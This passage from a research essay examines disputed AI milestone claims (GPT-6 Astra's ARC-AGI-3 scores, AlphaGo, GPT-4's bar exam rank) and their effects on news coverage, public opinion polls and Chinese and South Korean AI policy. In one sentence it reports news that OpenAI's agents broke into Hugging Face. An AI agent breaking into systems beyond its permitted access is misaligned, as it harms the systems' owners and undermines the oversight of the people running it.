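Other reporters kept the qualification on launch day. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, a story for VentureBeat, gave the 98.6% score from OpenAI's draft but warned that it came "with an important qualification". He explained that, according to OpenAI's own evaluation notes, Astra used the company's harness while the models it was compared with could run under different configurations. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, put the lower score in the headline. Deadline pressure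 therefore does little to explain why others left the qualification out.

Some Chinese reports were briefer. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra发布，欢迎来到AGI时代*, a short item for the news site DoNews, listed the 99.9% with no conditions. The summary at the top of 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) went further and combined three figures. According to this summary, Astra had jumped from 0.51% half a year earlier to 99.9%, far above the human average of 48%. Astra did not exist half a year earlier, and the figures came from quite different tests:

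| Figure | Who scored it | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51% | Apparently the best model when the test launched in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's plain interface, with the older and stricter human baseline |
| 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra in September | OpenAI's memory settings, semi-private games |
| 48% | The average human tester, as OpenAI estimated it | Public games |

Astra was still far better than the models from March. But a reader of that summary would think that one model's scores had risen on a single scale and passed the average person's.

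Forlini wrote in Fortune that OpenAI's live post gave Astra 99.99%, and both The Next Web and the Chinese portal Ifeng used that number. OpenAI's opening paragraph and ARC Prize's results both give 99.9%, so the extra nine was probably a slip. The difference doesn't matter in practice, but its repetition suggests that some reporters were taking figures from each other's stories without checking the original.

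### Whether the argument changed the tone

The dispute kept the result in the news for longer. Forlini's article and The Next Web's correction both dealt with problems with the numbers, and they gave other outlets something new to report. On 28 October, eight weeks after the launch, EconoTimes still had both scores in a headline, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*.

Some of the extra coverage was more dismissive. The headline of an article on Ifeng (凤凰网), *OpenAI GPT-6跑分作弊被抓包了* (2026), roughly means "OpenAI caught cheating on GPT-6's scores". The article's main evidence was Forlini's report on the revised figures, which gave both innocent and suspicious explanations for the changes. Ifeng reported that OpenAI had not responded to the controversy, although Forlini had quoted the company's reply.

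The same article also claimed that people inside OpenAI regarded Astra as the first true AGI, and it expressed eagerness for the company's next event. It criticized OpenAI's honesty more harshly than Forlini had but was more excited about the model, which makes it hard to place on a single scale from hype to dismissal.

Dismissive coverage didn't depend on the harness dispute either. On 4 September the French trade site LeMagIT ran a headline about independent evaluators tempering OpenAI's claims. The article relied on two testing firms, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which had found no major advance.

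Little evidence suggests that the argument made coverage more fearful. The most alarming of these articles, The Next Web's follow-up of 4 September, described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. It was alarming because of that incident and OpenAI's own statements about oversight, and it appeared before the site had noticed the difference in harnesses.

These are only a few articles, and they are not a random sample. A proper study would take every story on Astra from a fixed list of outlets over two months and code whether each one gave the test conditions, how far down they appeared, and whether it quoted anyone who disagreed. Doing the same for an undisputed milestone would show how much of the coverage was due to the dispute.

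### What the coders did not count

The existing studies recorded whether stories presented AI as a threat, a rival or something humanlike, and which hopes and concerns they mentioned. None was designed to check whether a story's facts were right or whether it reported dissent. Fast and Horvitz's coders, for instance, would probably have marked The Next Web's follow-up as an article with a concern about losing control, but nothing in their scheme would have recorded the mistake about human parity.

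News reports also left out many of the people affected. Minocher objects that news media relied on DeepMind's publications to explain AlphaGo, and that scholars who study the news and the company's statements repeat the omissions. Go players appear in such studies mostly as an audience, if at all. Minocher read more than 800 posts by players on Reddit from 2016 to 2020, along with the American Go Association's newsletters. Players on Reddit questioned DeepMind's account of its program, and the Go community built an alternative, Leela Zero. But the forum's users were mostly North American, so this evidence leaves out most players in East Asia, where Go is far more popular.

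Attention to the people involved can also correct the record. In several accounts, Lee Sedol leaves for a cigarette after AlphaGo's famous 37th move, but according to research that Minocher describes, he left before it. The order matters because leaving after the move would make him look shaken by it, rather than simply out for a smoke.

Even a perfect content analysis can't show what readers believed, since they may skip the article, distrust it or see only the headline. Finding out requires asking people, as Obozintsev did in a University of Delaware thesis. Obozintsev first did a small content analysis of three newspapers and a cable news network, identifying a "social progress" frame and a "Pandora's box" frame, and then tested how such frames affected people's opinions of AI.

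In a more limited check, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their coded paragraphs to recognise the fear of losing control, then ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. The fear became more common there too, so it wasn't confined to one newspaper's journalists. But Reddit users might have picked it up from the press, or Hawking and Musk might have influenced both groups.

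## What the public came to fear or expect

South Korean Go fans were downcast the morning after one of AlphaGo's wins over Lee Sedol in March 2016. "Last night was very gloomy," Jeong Ahram, the lead Go reporter at a large Seoul newspaper, told New Scientist. Gizmodo repeated the remark in *AlphaGo’s Domination Has South Korea Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*. In *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society*, Maeng (2018) treats "AlphaGo shock" and "the Fourth Industrial Revolution" as buzzwords of the period.

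*Us vs. Them* (Oh and colleagues, 2017) is based on interviews with 22 people in Korea about the AlphaGo match. The interviewees spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human being, and feared it might one day come back as a threat to human existence. The researchers called this relationship "confrontational", although DeepMind had promoted the match as cooperation between people and machines.

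A program that only plays Go can't threaten anybody's existence, so these people were presumably afraid of what might come after it. Critics were right to call AlphaGo narrow, but that would have done little to reassure people who saw it as an early sign of something broader. Kim (김, 2017) describes the match in *알파고 사례 연구* as an extended Turing test, with AlphaGo as the machine, Lee as the human witness and society as the judge. On this view, AlphaGo's technical performance mattered less than how people judged it.

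Twenty-two interviews can show how people talked about AlphaGo but not how many felt the same way. YouGov (2016) surveyed 5,018 British adults on 18 March, three days after the last game. It told them that a Google program had beaten "the world champion" at Go, which overstated Lee's position, and asked whether they were more excited or afraid about AI's possibilities. None of the three answers had a majority (31%, 32% and 37%). *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) cites a British Science Association survey published the same week, in which 36% feared that AI would destroy humanity. Neither organisation had a comparable survey from before the match, so these figures can't show whether AlphaGo frightened anyone in Britain.

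In Korean Go, the shock wore off. In *When AI Becomes Routine*, Kwak (2026) analysed about 1,900 hours of Korean Go commentary from 2016 to 2025. In the most recent period, the two main Go channels showed a graph of AI estimates of each player's chances of winning for about 98% of broadcast time, yet only 2.63% of commentary sentences were recognisably about AI or its output. Commentators increasingly quoted the numbers without mentioning their source. Kwak interprets this as a sign that AI has become ordinary, but concedes that commentators may see no need to describe a graph that viewers can already see.

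### What Go players made of AlphaGo

The players in Minocher's study argued more about what AlphaGo's strength meant than about whether it was strong. When *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the win over Fan Hui, its editors wrote that such a machine "becomes an oracle" and that intuitive machines would "demand faith". Players on Reddit and in the Go associations' journals replied that one win over Fan was not mastery, and many doubted that AlphaGo would beat Lee. After AlphaGo beat him, the Korean Baduk Association gave the program an honorary 9-dan, the highest professional rank. Minocher points out that the association relied on game records and months of expert analysis rather than the faith the editors had described.

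In one popular thread, players also hoped to use the program to study endgames, create practice problems and review their own games. They doubted that it would ever "solve" Go by finding the perfect move in every position. One player complained that they had lost interest in the game because AI had mastered it. Another answered that the two best chess programs had very different styles, so stronger machines might reveal new depths in Go as well.

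DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so players couldn't use it. In October 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto calculated that repeating the training of its successor, AlphaGo Zero, would take about 1,700 years on his own hardware, so he asked for volunteers to share the work. By February 2021 their program, Leela Zero, had played more than 21 million training games against itself, and 59 people had contributed code. Minocher describes a study of 1.3 million moves by professionals, which used South Korea's military service as a natural experiment. Players with access to open programs made better decisions once they could see the programs' reasoning, but players in the army, who had no access, did not.

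These players accepted the result, rejected the grandest interpretation of it and came to use the AI as a training tool. Their response was very different from the dread in the Korean interviews, but the two studies covered different people at different times. Minocher followed a mostly North American forum for years, and anyone upset enough to give up Go would probably have stopped posting. He also interpreted the posts rather than counting how many expressed fear.

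### Polls before and after the milestones

We can tell whether fear rose after a milestone only if pollsters asked the same question before and after it. Few did so around AlphaGo. Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) repeated questions from April 2015, so its series is one of the few that span both AlphaGo and ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) covers the years since 2021, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers those since 2023. In Korea, Hankook Research (한국리서치) has asked about feelings towards AI since 2023 and has no data from before 2020 (*2025년 인공지능 인식조사*, 2025).

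| Poll | Answer | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monmouth University Polling Institute | Very or somewhat worried that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | April 2015: 44%; January 2023: 55% |
| Monmouth University Polling Institute | AI would do society more harm than good | April 2015: 42%; January 2023: 41% |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | November 2021: 37%; December 2022: 38%; August 2023: 52%; August 2024: 51%; June 2025: 50%; June 2026: 52% |
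| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 2023: 40%; 2025: 31%; 2026: 39% |
| Hankook Research | Feels fear about recent advances in AI | April 2023: 58%; June 2024: 61%; June 2025: 60% |

Monmouth's 11-point rise in existential worry is too large to be sampling error, but it could have happened at any time in almost eight years that included AlphaGo, many films and headlines about dangerous AI, and the first two months of ChatGPT. Other answers hardly changed. In 2015, before AlphaGo, 72% already thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and 73% thought so in 2023. The share expecting more harm than good has also changed little since 1987, when another polling firm asked the same question and found 39%, a decade before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

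In both Monmouth polls, worry was similar however much people had heard about AI. This suggests that news about AI's achievements didn't cause the extra worry, but it is not conclusive, because differences in education could have hidden an effect of the news. In its 2015 release, the Monmouth University Polling Institute reported that 28% of college graduates were worried, compared with 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Graduates were also much more likely to have heard a lot about AI.

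Concern in Pew's series rose sharply only once, from 38% to 52%, between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. The December survey began 12 days after the release of ChatGPT, so the release had little or no immediate effect. In the following months, OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam score, Martínez published his recalculation, and hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Millions of people also tried chatbots. The poll can't separate these causes. Concern did not fall after Martínez's recalculation, but probably few people heard about it.

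Since then, Pew's overall figure has barely moved. It was 50% in June 2025, three months after GPT-4.5 passed its Turing test, and 52% a year later, after two companies had reported gold-level scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. Gallup's figure fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, when AI passed several famous tests, which suggests that such passes don't reliably make people more fearful. These surveys are too old to show any reaction to GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

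Young Americans have become more wary of AI, even though the overall averages have held steady. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup found a similar rise in job fears among young adults. Worry about work seems a more likely explanation than any landmark test, since young people are starting their careers and a puzzle score matters little to them.

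In 2025, 46% of Koreans aged 18 to 29 felt fear about advances in AI, the lowest share of any age group, compared with 66% of people in their fifties. Among Koreans overall, 79% felt hopeful anticipation and 60% felt fear, so at least 39% felt both. People who were interested in AI were more likely than others to feel hopeful and also more likely to feel afraid.

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports a survey in eight countries that asked people what feelings came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". Only 6% of South Koreans gave an answer that the researchers classed as excited, the lowest share of any country surveyed. People may not think of hope unprompted but still say yes when a pollster names it, so the gap between this 6% and Hankook Research's 79% doesn't show that Koreans became more enthusiastic.

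### Experiments on news and arguments

Experiments can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in polls. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what each group read would differ only in content.

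Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which participants in every group thought were more likely than a catastrophe. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it distracts institutions.

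Monmouth's finding that most Americans worry about an existential threat doesn't necessarily contradict Hoes and Gilardi's results, because people can worry about something they think unlikely. A person can be quite worried about a 5% chance of extinction and still consider misinformation far more probable. Hoes and Gilardi began asking about capability, likelihood and impact separately because they realised that their first experiment had blurred the three.

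A live argument also seems able to shift opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

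Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matched surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

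The study had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers because they were asked twice or felt they ought to agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. Still, the pattern by familiarity is what one would expect if arguments affect newcomers most. Everyone heard both the case for alarm and objections to it, so the study can't show whether the objections made the increase smaller.

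### Doubting AI and worrying about it

Americans tend to rate AI's abilities below people's and worry about it anyway. They still think AI does worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and giving medical advice. Yet 79% expect it to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58% had little or no trust in AI, while most thought companies were investing too much in it and most expected it to make jobs harder to find. These totals don't show how many people hold both views. If only a bare majority expected jobs to become harder to find, for example, as few as 8% of people could have held that view and also had little or no trust in AI.

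One person might consistently hold both views for several reasons. An employer can replace staff with a system that does the work badly, so even a worker who considers AI overrated may have good reason to fear for their job. Someone can also discount current results but worry about future ones. Many Americans are uneasy about the pace of progress. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of adults held that view, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. A person who thinks a company exaggerated a test score may also trust its safety promises less.

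Partial doubt has a similar effect. A reader who learns that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness might decide the 99.9% score was overblown, but still be more impressed and more worried than before hearing about either score.

A dispute might also raise worry just by keeping AI in the news. *The guarded engagement loop* describes the theory of the social amplification of risk, in which news media act as "amplification stations" that can make a danger seem larger than technical estimates indicate. But doubt can also reduce fear, as Krauthammer's alarm at Deep Blue suggests. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people fear the machine's ability or what its owners will do with it.

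### An experiment on disputed results

Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of news that people read, but not whether a test result came with criticism. Researchers could adapt their method to do that. They would randomly assign people to read one of five texts:

- an article unrelated to AI
- a short report that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3
- the same report with an extra paragraph of neutral background
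- the same report with a paragraph explaining that Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness
- the same report with a paragraph in which experts accept the score but deny that it shows general intelligence

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the result. Comparing each of the last two groups with the third would show the effect of each kind of criticism, and the neutral paragraph would rule out article length as the cause. Participants would say whether they believed the score, how capable they thought AI was, how likely and serious they considered various harms, and how far they trusted the company. Researchers could then see whether people who doubted the score also worried less. A second survey two weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

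The experiment would need to be large. Suppose that criticism changes answers by 0.125 points on a five-point scale, half the effect of the existential-risk headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, and that answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two groups, researchers would need about

15.7 × (1.2 / 0.125)² ≈ 1,450

people in each, or 7,250 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three experiments.

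A second version could copy the delay between claim and correction in the bar exam case. Participants would read that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% and answer the questions. A week later, they would read Martínez's recalculation and answer again, while a comparison group would read an unrelated article instead. If worry stayed high after people had accepted the correction, that would be direct evidence that a result can keep frightening people who no longer believe it.

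## Whether disputed milestones moved governments

Governments publish dated plans and budgets, so their reactions are easier to trace than the public's. But a plan that appears soon after a famous match may have been in preparation for years. To judge whether the match caused it, we also need to know what officials wrote, what their advisers said, and what other reasons they had to pursue AI.

The best-known claim about a government's reaction is that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the United States responded by spending heavily on science and setting up NASA. In *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, Allen explains that Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it. He thinks China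 drew the same two conclusions about AI from AlphaGo.

### Where the Sputnik claim comes from

The main evidence comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. They spoke to the New York Times in July 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, released a national AI plan. Quartz summarised the Times report as saying that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan's ambitions. An article carried by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, said the two professors had helped shape the plan, so they were well placed to know. But they probably also worked in the field that was about to get the money, and because they are anonymous, nobody can ask them exactly what they saw.

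It isn't clear which match the professors meant. In the passage reprinted in AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*, their remark directly follows a mention of Ke Jie's defeat in May 2017, and they say that "the event" opened the way for new funds. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, connects the remark with Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 and adds that officials immediately reconsidered their AI strategy. Allen also dates the Sputnik moment to 2016.

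Kai-Fu Lee, who made the phrase famous, tells the story through the Ke Jie match. In a book excerpt published by the Canadian broadcaster TVO, he describes the mood in Zhongguancun, the Beijing technology district where his investment fund is based. His account is good evidence of how entrepreneurs there felt, but it is little evidence of how the State Council reacted. Harvard's Belfer Center later published an account, based on Lee's book, in which China's AI push began with President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the Go champion's defeat. That would be the most direct link of all, but establishing it would require a source closer to Xi than Lee, an investor.

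The phrase was also useful to the people who repeated it. Allen used it to argue that the United States should spend more on AI research, at a time when the Trump administration had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's AI budget by 10%. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, studied Chinese policy documents and news reports and did fieldwork in two cities. She found that international investors and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in similar ways. That may explain why the slogan spread so well, but it doesn't show that the slogan was false.

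### What China had already planned

China's plans for AI began before AlphaGo played Lee, and several more came out between the two matches.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2015 | The State Council issues guidance on "Internet Plus", a programme to bring the internet into other industries |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol loses to AlphaGo |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese agencies publish a robotics plan; Japan sets up an AI strategy council |
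| May 2016 | Chinese agencies publish a three-year "Internet Plus" plan for AI |
| July 2016 | China announces 15 science "megaprojects", none of them on AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two papers on AI |
| February 2017 | China adds AI as a sixteenth megaproject and agrees to fund a research laboratory led by the search company Baidu |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie loses to AlphaGo |
| 8 July 2017 | The State Council completes its AI plan |
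| 20 July 2017 | The State Council releases the plan |

The May 2016 plan was prepared to carry out the 2015 guidance, according to its own text, translated in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2022). It came out only two months after Lee's defeat, and its drafters may have hurried or expanded it after the match, but the work would have happened anyway.

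The government's list of megaprojects is more informative. AI was missing from it four months after Lee's defeat, which is surprising if the defeat had made officials rethink their strategy at once, unless they had settled the list before March. AI was added in February 2017, on a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and the designation brought substantial funding. So AI rose in the government's priorities during the year after the Lee match. Ke Jie's defeat came too late to explain that rise, and only about six weeks before the State Council finished its long and detailed plan.

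Ding calls the Lee match a turning point in China's view of AI, but he also lists as a myth the idea that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan. He says the plan formalised investments that ministries, cities and companies were already making. A 2016 government document, for instance, had ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks for developing new industries. He considers economic benefit the main immediate reason for China's interest. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes a commercial boom at the time, with mid-sized technology companies showing off self-driving cars and investors' schedules full of meetings with chatbot start-ups.

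Foreign governments were another influence. A timeline by SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute, shows that much happened in AI policy in 2016. After its two October papers, the White House published a third, on AI and the economy, in December. Ding found evidence that Chinese officials used American strategy in particular as a reference point. These influences may overlap with AlphaGo's, since a match that alarmed one government could have led it to publish a plan that alarmed another.

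Two people involved in the plan said AlphaGo played a role in it. AlphaGo probably raised the priority of work that was already under way, and the Lee match is much more likely to have had this effect than the Ke Jie match.

### What the State Council wrote

The State Council's AI plan opens by explaining why China needed one, without mentioning Go or AlphaGo. In the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council attributes AI's progress to the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science. It says that the major developed countries are making AI a national strategy, and that AI can drive economic growth and help with an ageing population. It admits that China lacks major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and is behind in high-end chips. Vice-minister Wang Zhigang also credited the internet,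 big data, supercomputers and neuroscience when he presented the plan, according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017).

The targets are mostly industrial. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Ding calculated that the first target meant growing the industry tenfold in three years.

One item in the plan's list of research topics, "deep intensive learning", is almost certainly a translation of deep reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo used to improve by playing itself. The list also includes "small-sample learning", an ability AlphaGo clearly lacked. But any survey of machine learning in 2017 would have included both topics, so the list is weak evidence that the match influenced the plan.

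The omission of AlphaGo from the opening is also weak evidence. A State Council drafter who had been deeply impressed by AlphaGo might still have left it out, because an American-owned program had beaten China's best player, Ke Jie, in China, where Google's services were blocked. Kania (2017) reports in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that censors forbade websites to stream the match live. The subject was acceptable in official settings by 2018 at the latest, when a senior scientist discussed it in a lecture to the standing committee of China's legislature.

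### The Chinese military

Kania's evidence about the armed forces is stronger than the evidence about the civilian plan. She published it on 5 June 2017, more than six weeks before the State Council released its plan, so she was not interpreting the match in light of the plan. She writes that the Chinese military usually learns from other countries' wars, but that its thinking about AI had been influenced "not by a war but by a game". Lee's defeat appears to have led to high-level seminars and symposiums on what AI would mean for warfare.

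Strategists in the People's Liberation Army thought AlphaGo had shown that AI could help commanders make decisions, since Go also requires complex analysis and planning. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which fighting becomes too fast for people to follow. Keeping a human in charge of each decision might then become a disadvantage.

This is a big leap from a board game with fixed rules and no hidden information. Kania describes AlphaGo as narrow AI, though she expected its methods to spread. The strategists seem to have treated Go as a model of command, just as people once treated chess as a model of thought. Their seminars show that the match directed military attention to AI in command, but Kania doesn't trace a particular weapon or budget to the match.

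### South Korea's trillion won

On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game, the South Korean government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won in AI by 2020. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) gives this as $863 million. Under the plan, Samsung, LG, Hyundai Motor and other companies would set up a research institute, and the state would fund its main projects. President Park Geun-hye said that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught the country the importance of AI "before it is too late".

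In this case, the evidence includes a public statement by the head of government, and the announcement came almost immediately after the match. The World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*, which two of the bank's digital specialists wrote shortly after the match, also describes the strategy as a response to soaring public attention.

Most of the money, however, was not new. Lee Dong-wook (이동욱, 2016), a researcher at the state institute that evaluates research spending, added up what the government was already spending on AI and related fields and projected it forward:

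| Year | Spending already expected (billion won) |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | 135.2 |
| 2017 | 142.0 |
| 2018 | 145.4 |
| 2019 | 155.1 |
| 2020 | 166.4 |
| Total | 744.1 |

The new money was therefore about

1,000 − 744.1 = 255.9 billion won,

or roughly a quarter of the headline sum. At McFaul and colleagues' exchange rate that is about $220 million over five years. The exact figure depends on the projection and on what counts as AI. More than a third of the 2016 spending went to brain science and brain engineering. Machine learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, got 2.9 billion won, or about 2%, although the experts Lee Dong-wook surveyed rated it the most important of the core technologies.

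Some of the other pledges that week also drew on earlier plans. A newspaper columnist listed 30 billion won for AI research among the science ministry's responses to the match, but this was probably not new money. In January, six weeks before the first game, the Korean press had reported that the government planned to spend the same sum on AI. On 14 March, with one game still to play, the trade ministry promised to raise its yearly AI research funding for robots, drones and self-driving cars from 13 billion to 20 billion won. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reports that the science ministry decided at about that time to speed up its work on AI, including the new institute.

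Officials had been thinking about AI well before the match. Between August and December 2015, a team led by Oh Jin-tae (오진태, 2015) at a state research institute wrote a study for the national science advisory council on how to make Korea more competitive in AI. The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" had also been popular since the Davos meeting in January 2016, and many officials would have wanted an AI policy for that reason. The response also followed what McFaul and colleagues call "a well-worn playbook", in which the Korean state has picked industries and directed money to them since the 1960s.

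So the AlphaGo match probably explains the date of the announcement, the extra quarter of the money, and some of the urgency that followed. In August 2016 the government made AI one of five national growth projects, with a budget of 768 billion won. The companies' institute opened in October. Three years later, the presidential statement in the South Korean government's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019) still mentioned AlphaGo's victory over "the world's strongest 9-dan Go player".

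### What the Korean critics objected to

Korean critics attacked the spending plan from the day it came out, but they didn't dismiss AlphaGo's win as unimportant. In *The AI economy*, a Korea JoongAng Daily column dated 17 March, Rah Hyun-cheol agreed that AI badly needed public money but worried that the state would meddle and demand quick results, as it had before. Rah wrote that it had once asked scientists for a Korean alternative to the MS-DOS operating system and later for "K-Tube", which appeared six months after YouTube took off, and that few people remembered either. Five leading universities were protesting at the time that the government judged research by the quantity of its output.

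Lee Min-hwa, a professor at the science university KAIST, told ETNews that open-source challenge projects would do more good than large state-led ones, and that the rules on data and cloud computing urgently needed to change. The day before Rah's column, the Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *The AlphaGo shock* had called for a long-term plan that didn't chase short-term profit.

Some of these worries proved justified. Lee Dong-wook reported that once the government had announced the money, ministries and companies competed fiercely for it, and some just relabeled existing projects as AI. The NZ Herald later quoted a critic who said that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" after the match, while the country still had too few software engineers. Korea Exposé reported that a year after the match, the government had put 20.2 billion won into public-private AI projects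 and planned to train 6,500 experts for new industries.

None of this criticism delayed the announcement. Two days left little time to debate whether skill at Go carries over to medicine or manufacturing, or whether Korea needed its own version of DeepMind. The haste may have done some harm, because the government could have noticed how little it was spending on machine learning if it had waited six months.

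### Narrow AI as a reason to spend

Chinese officials heard the main objection to AlphaGo, that it could only play Go, but this didn't make AI seem less urgent to them. The clearest example is the lecture to the legislature's standing committee in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Tan, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the legislators that AlphaGo was an example of specialised AI, which had made great breakthroughs, while general AI was "still in its starting phase". He said current systems had "IQ, but not EQ".

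Tan used AlphaGo to argue for basic research, since DeepMind had worked on fundamental questions for a long time before it succeeded. He also warned that unrealistic goals had caused several of the field's past slumps, and said the state should set goals in stages. He stressed that the major developed countries had all made AI a national strategy.

Tan gave his lecture a year after the plan came out, so the lecture can't have influenced it. But it shows how someone can accept that a milestone was narrow and still want the government to act. A technology that beats people at one task at a time could still transform factories and hospitals, and a government worried about its rivals doesn't need to believe in general AI to fund that technology. If the argument over what AlphaGo proved affected Chinese policy at all, it probably redirected some effort towards basic research. Even that is uncertain,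 because Chinese scientists had other reasons to ask for basic research.

### GPT-4's exam score in Washington

The bar exam dispute had less chance to influence American politicians than its fame suggests. On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, along with Gary Marcus and an IBM executive. Martínez posted his recalculation two days later, too late to affect the hearing.

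The hearing had more obvious causes than an exam score. Millions of people were using ChatGPT, and Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the session with a speech that ChatGPT wrote and voice-cloning software read in his voice. Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most powerful models, so OpenAI was helping to shape the debate directly, whatever senators thought of its test results.

Test scores may have influenced governments indirectly through the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's launch. Its signatories asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. They wrote that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and cited OpenAI's technical report, which contains the bar exam percentile. But that report also covers many other exams and benchmarks, and the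 signatories had many worries that didn't depend on any of them.

At least one official report mentioned AI's performance on the bar exam. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in his 2023 year-end report on the federal courts that AI could apparently "even pass the bar exam". He gave no percentile, so Martínez's correction didn't affect the claim. Roberts also warned about AI systems that invent legal cases and predicted that human judges would be around for a while, but neither point depended on GPT-4's exact rank.

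### AGI as a term in a contract

Private contracts can give a milestone claim legal consequences without government approval. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft covered only technology developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. If the board had declared AGI, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, could have lost access to the company's most valuable work. OpenAI publicly defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that is open to dispute. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial threshold, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. A perfect score on a puzzle test would not have met that threshold or OpenAI's public definition.

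The October 2025 agreement gave the final decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI to a panel of experts instead of OpenAI, and it made that decision matter less. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any released after AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Under those terms, an executive telling reporters that AGI had arrived would not have changed these arrangements unless the panel agreed.

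## Reporting practices that could reduce confusion

Several arguments about landmark tests depended on facts that somebody already knew but most readers did not. OpenAI knew which settings had produced Astra's 99.9%, and whoever placed GPT-4 in the top 10% of bar exam takers could have specified the comparison group. Stating such facts clearly takes little effort and would have shortened those arguments, though it would have done much less to resolve the argument over whether Astra is AGI.

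### Audits of current practice

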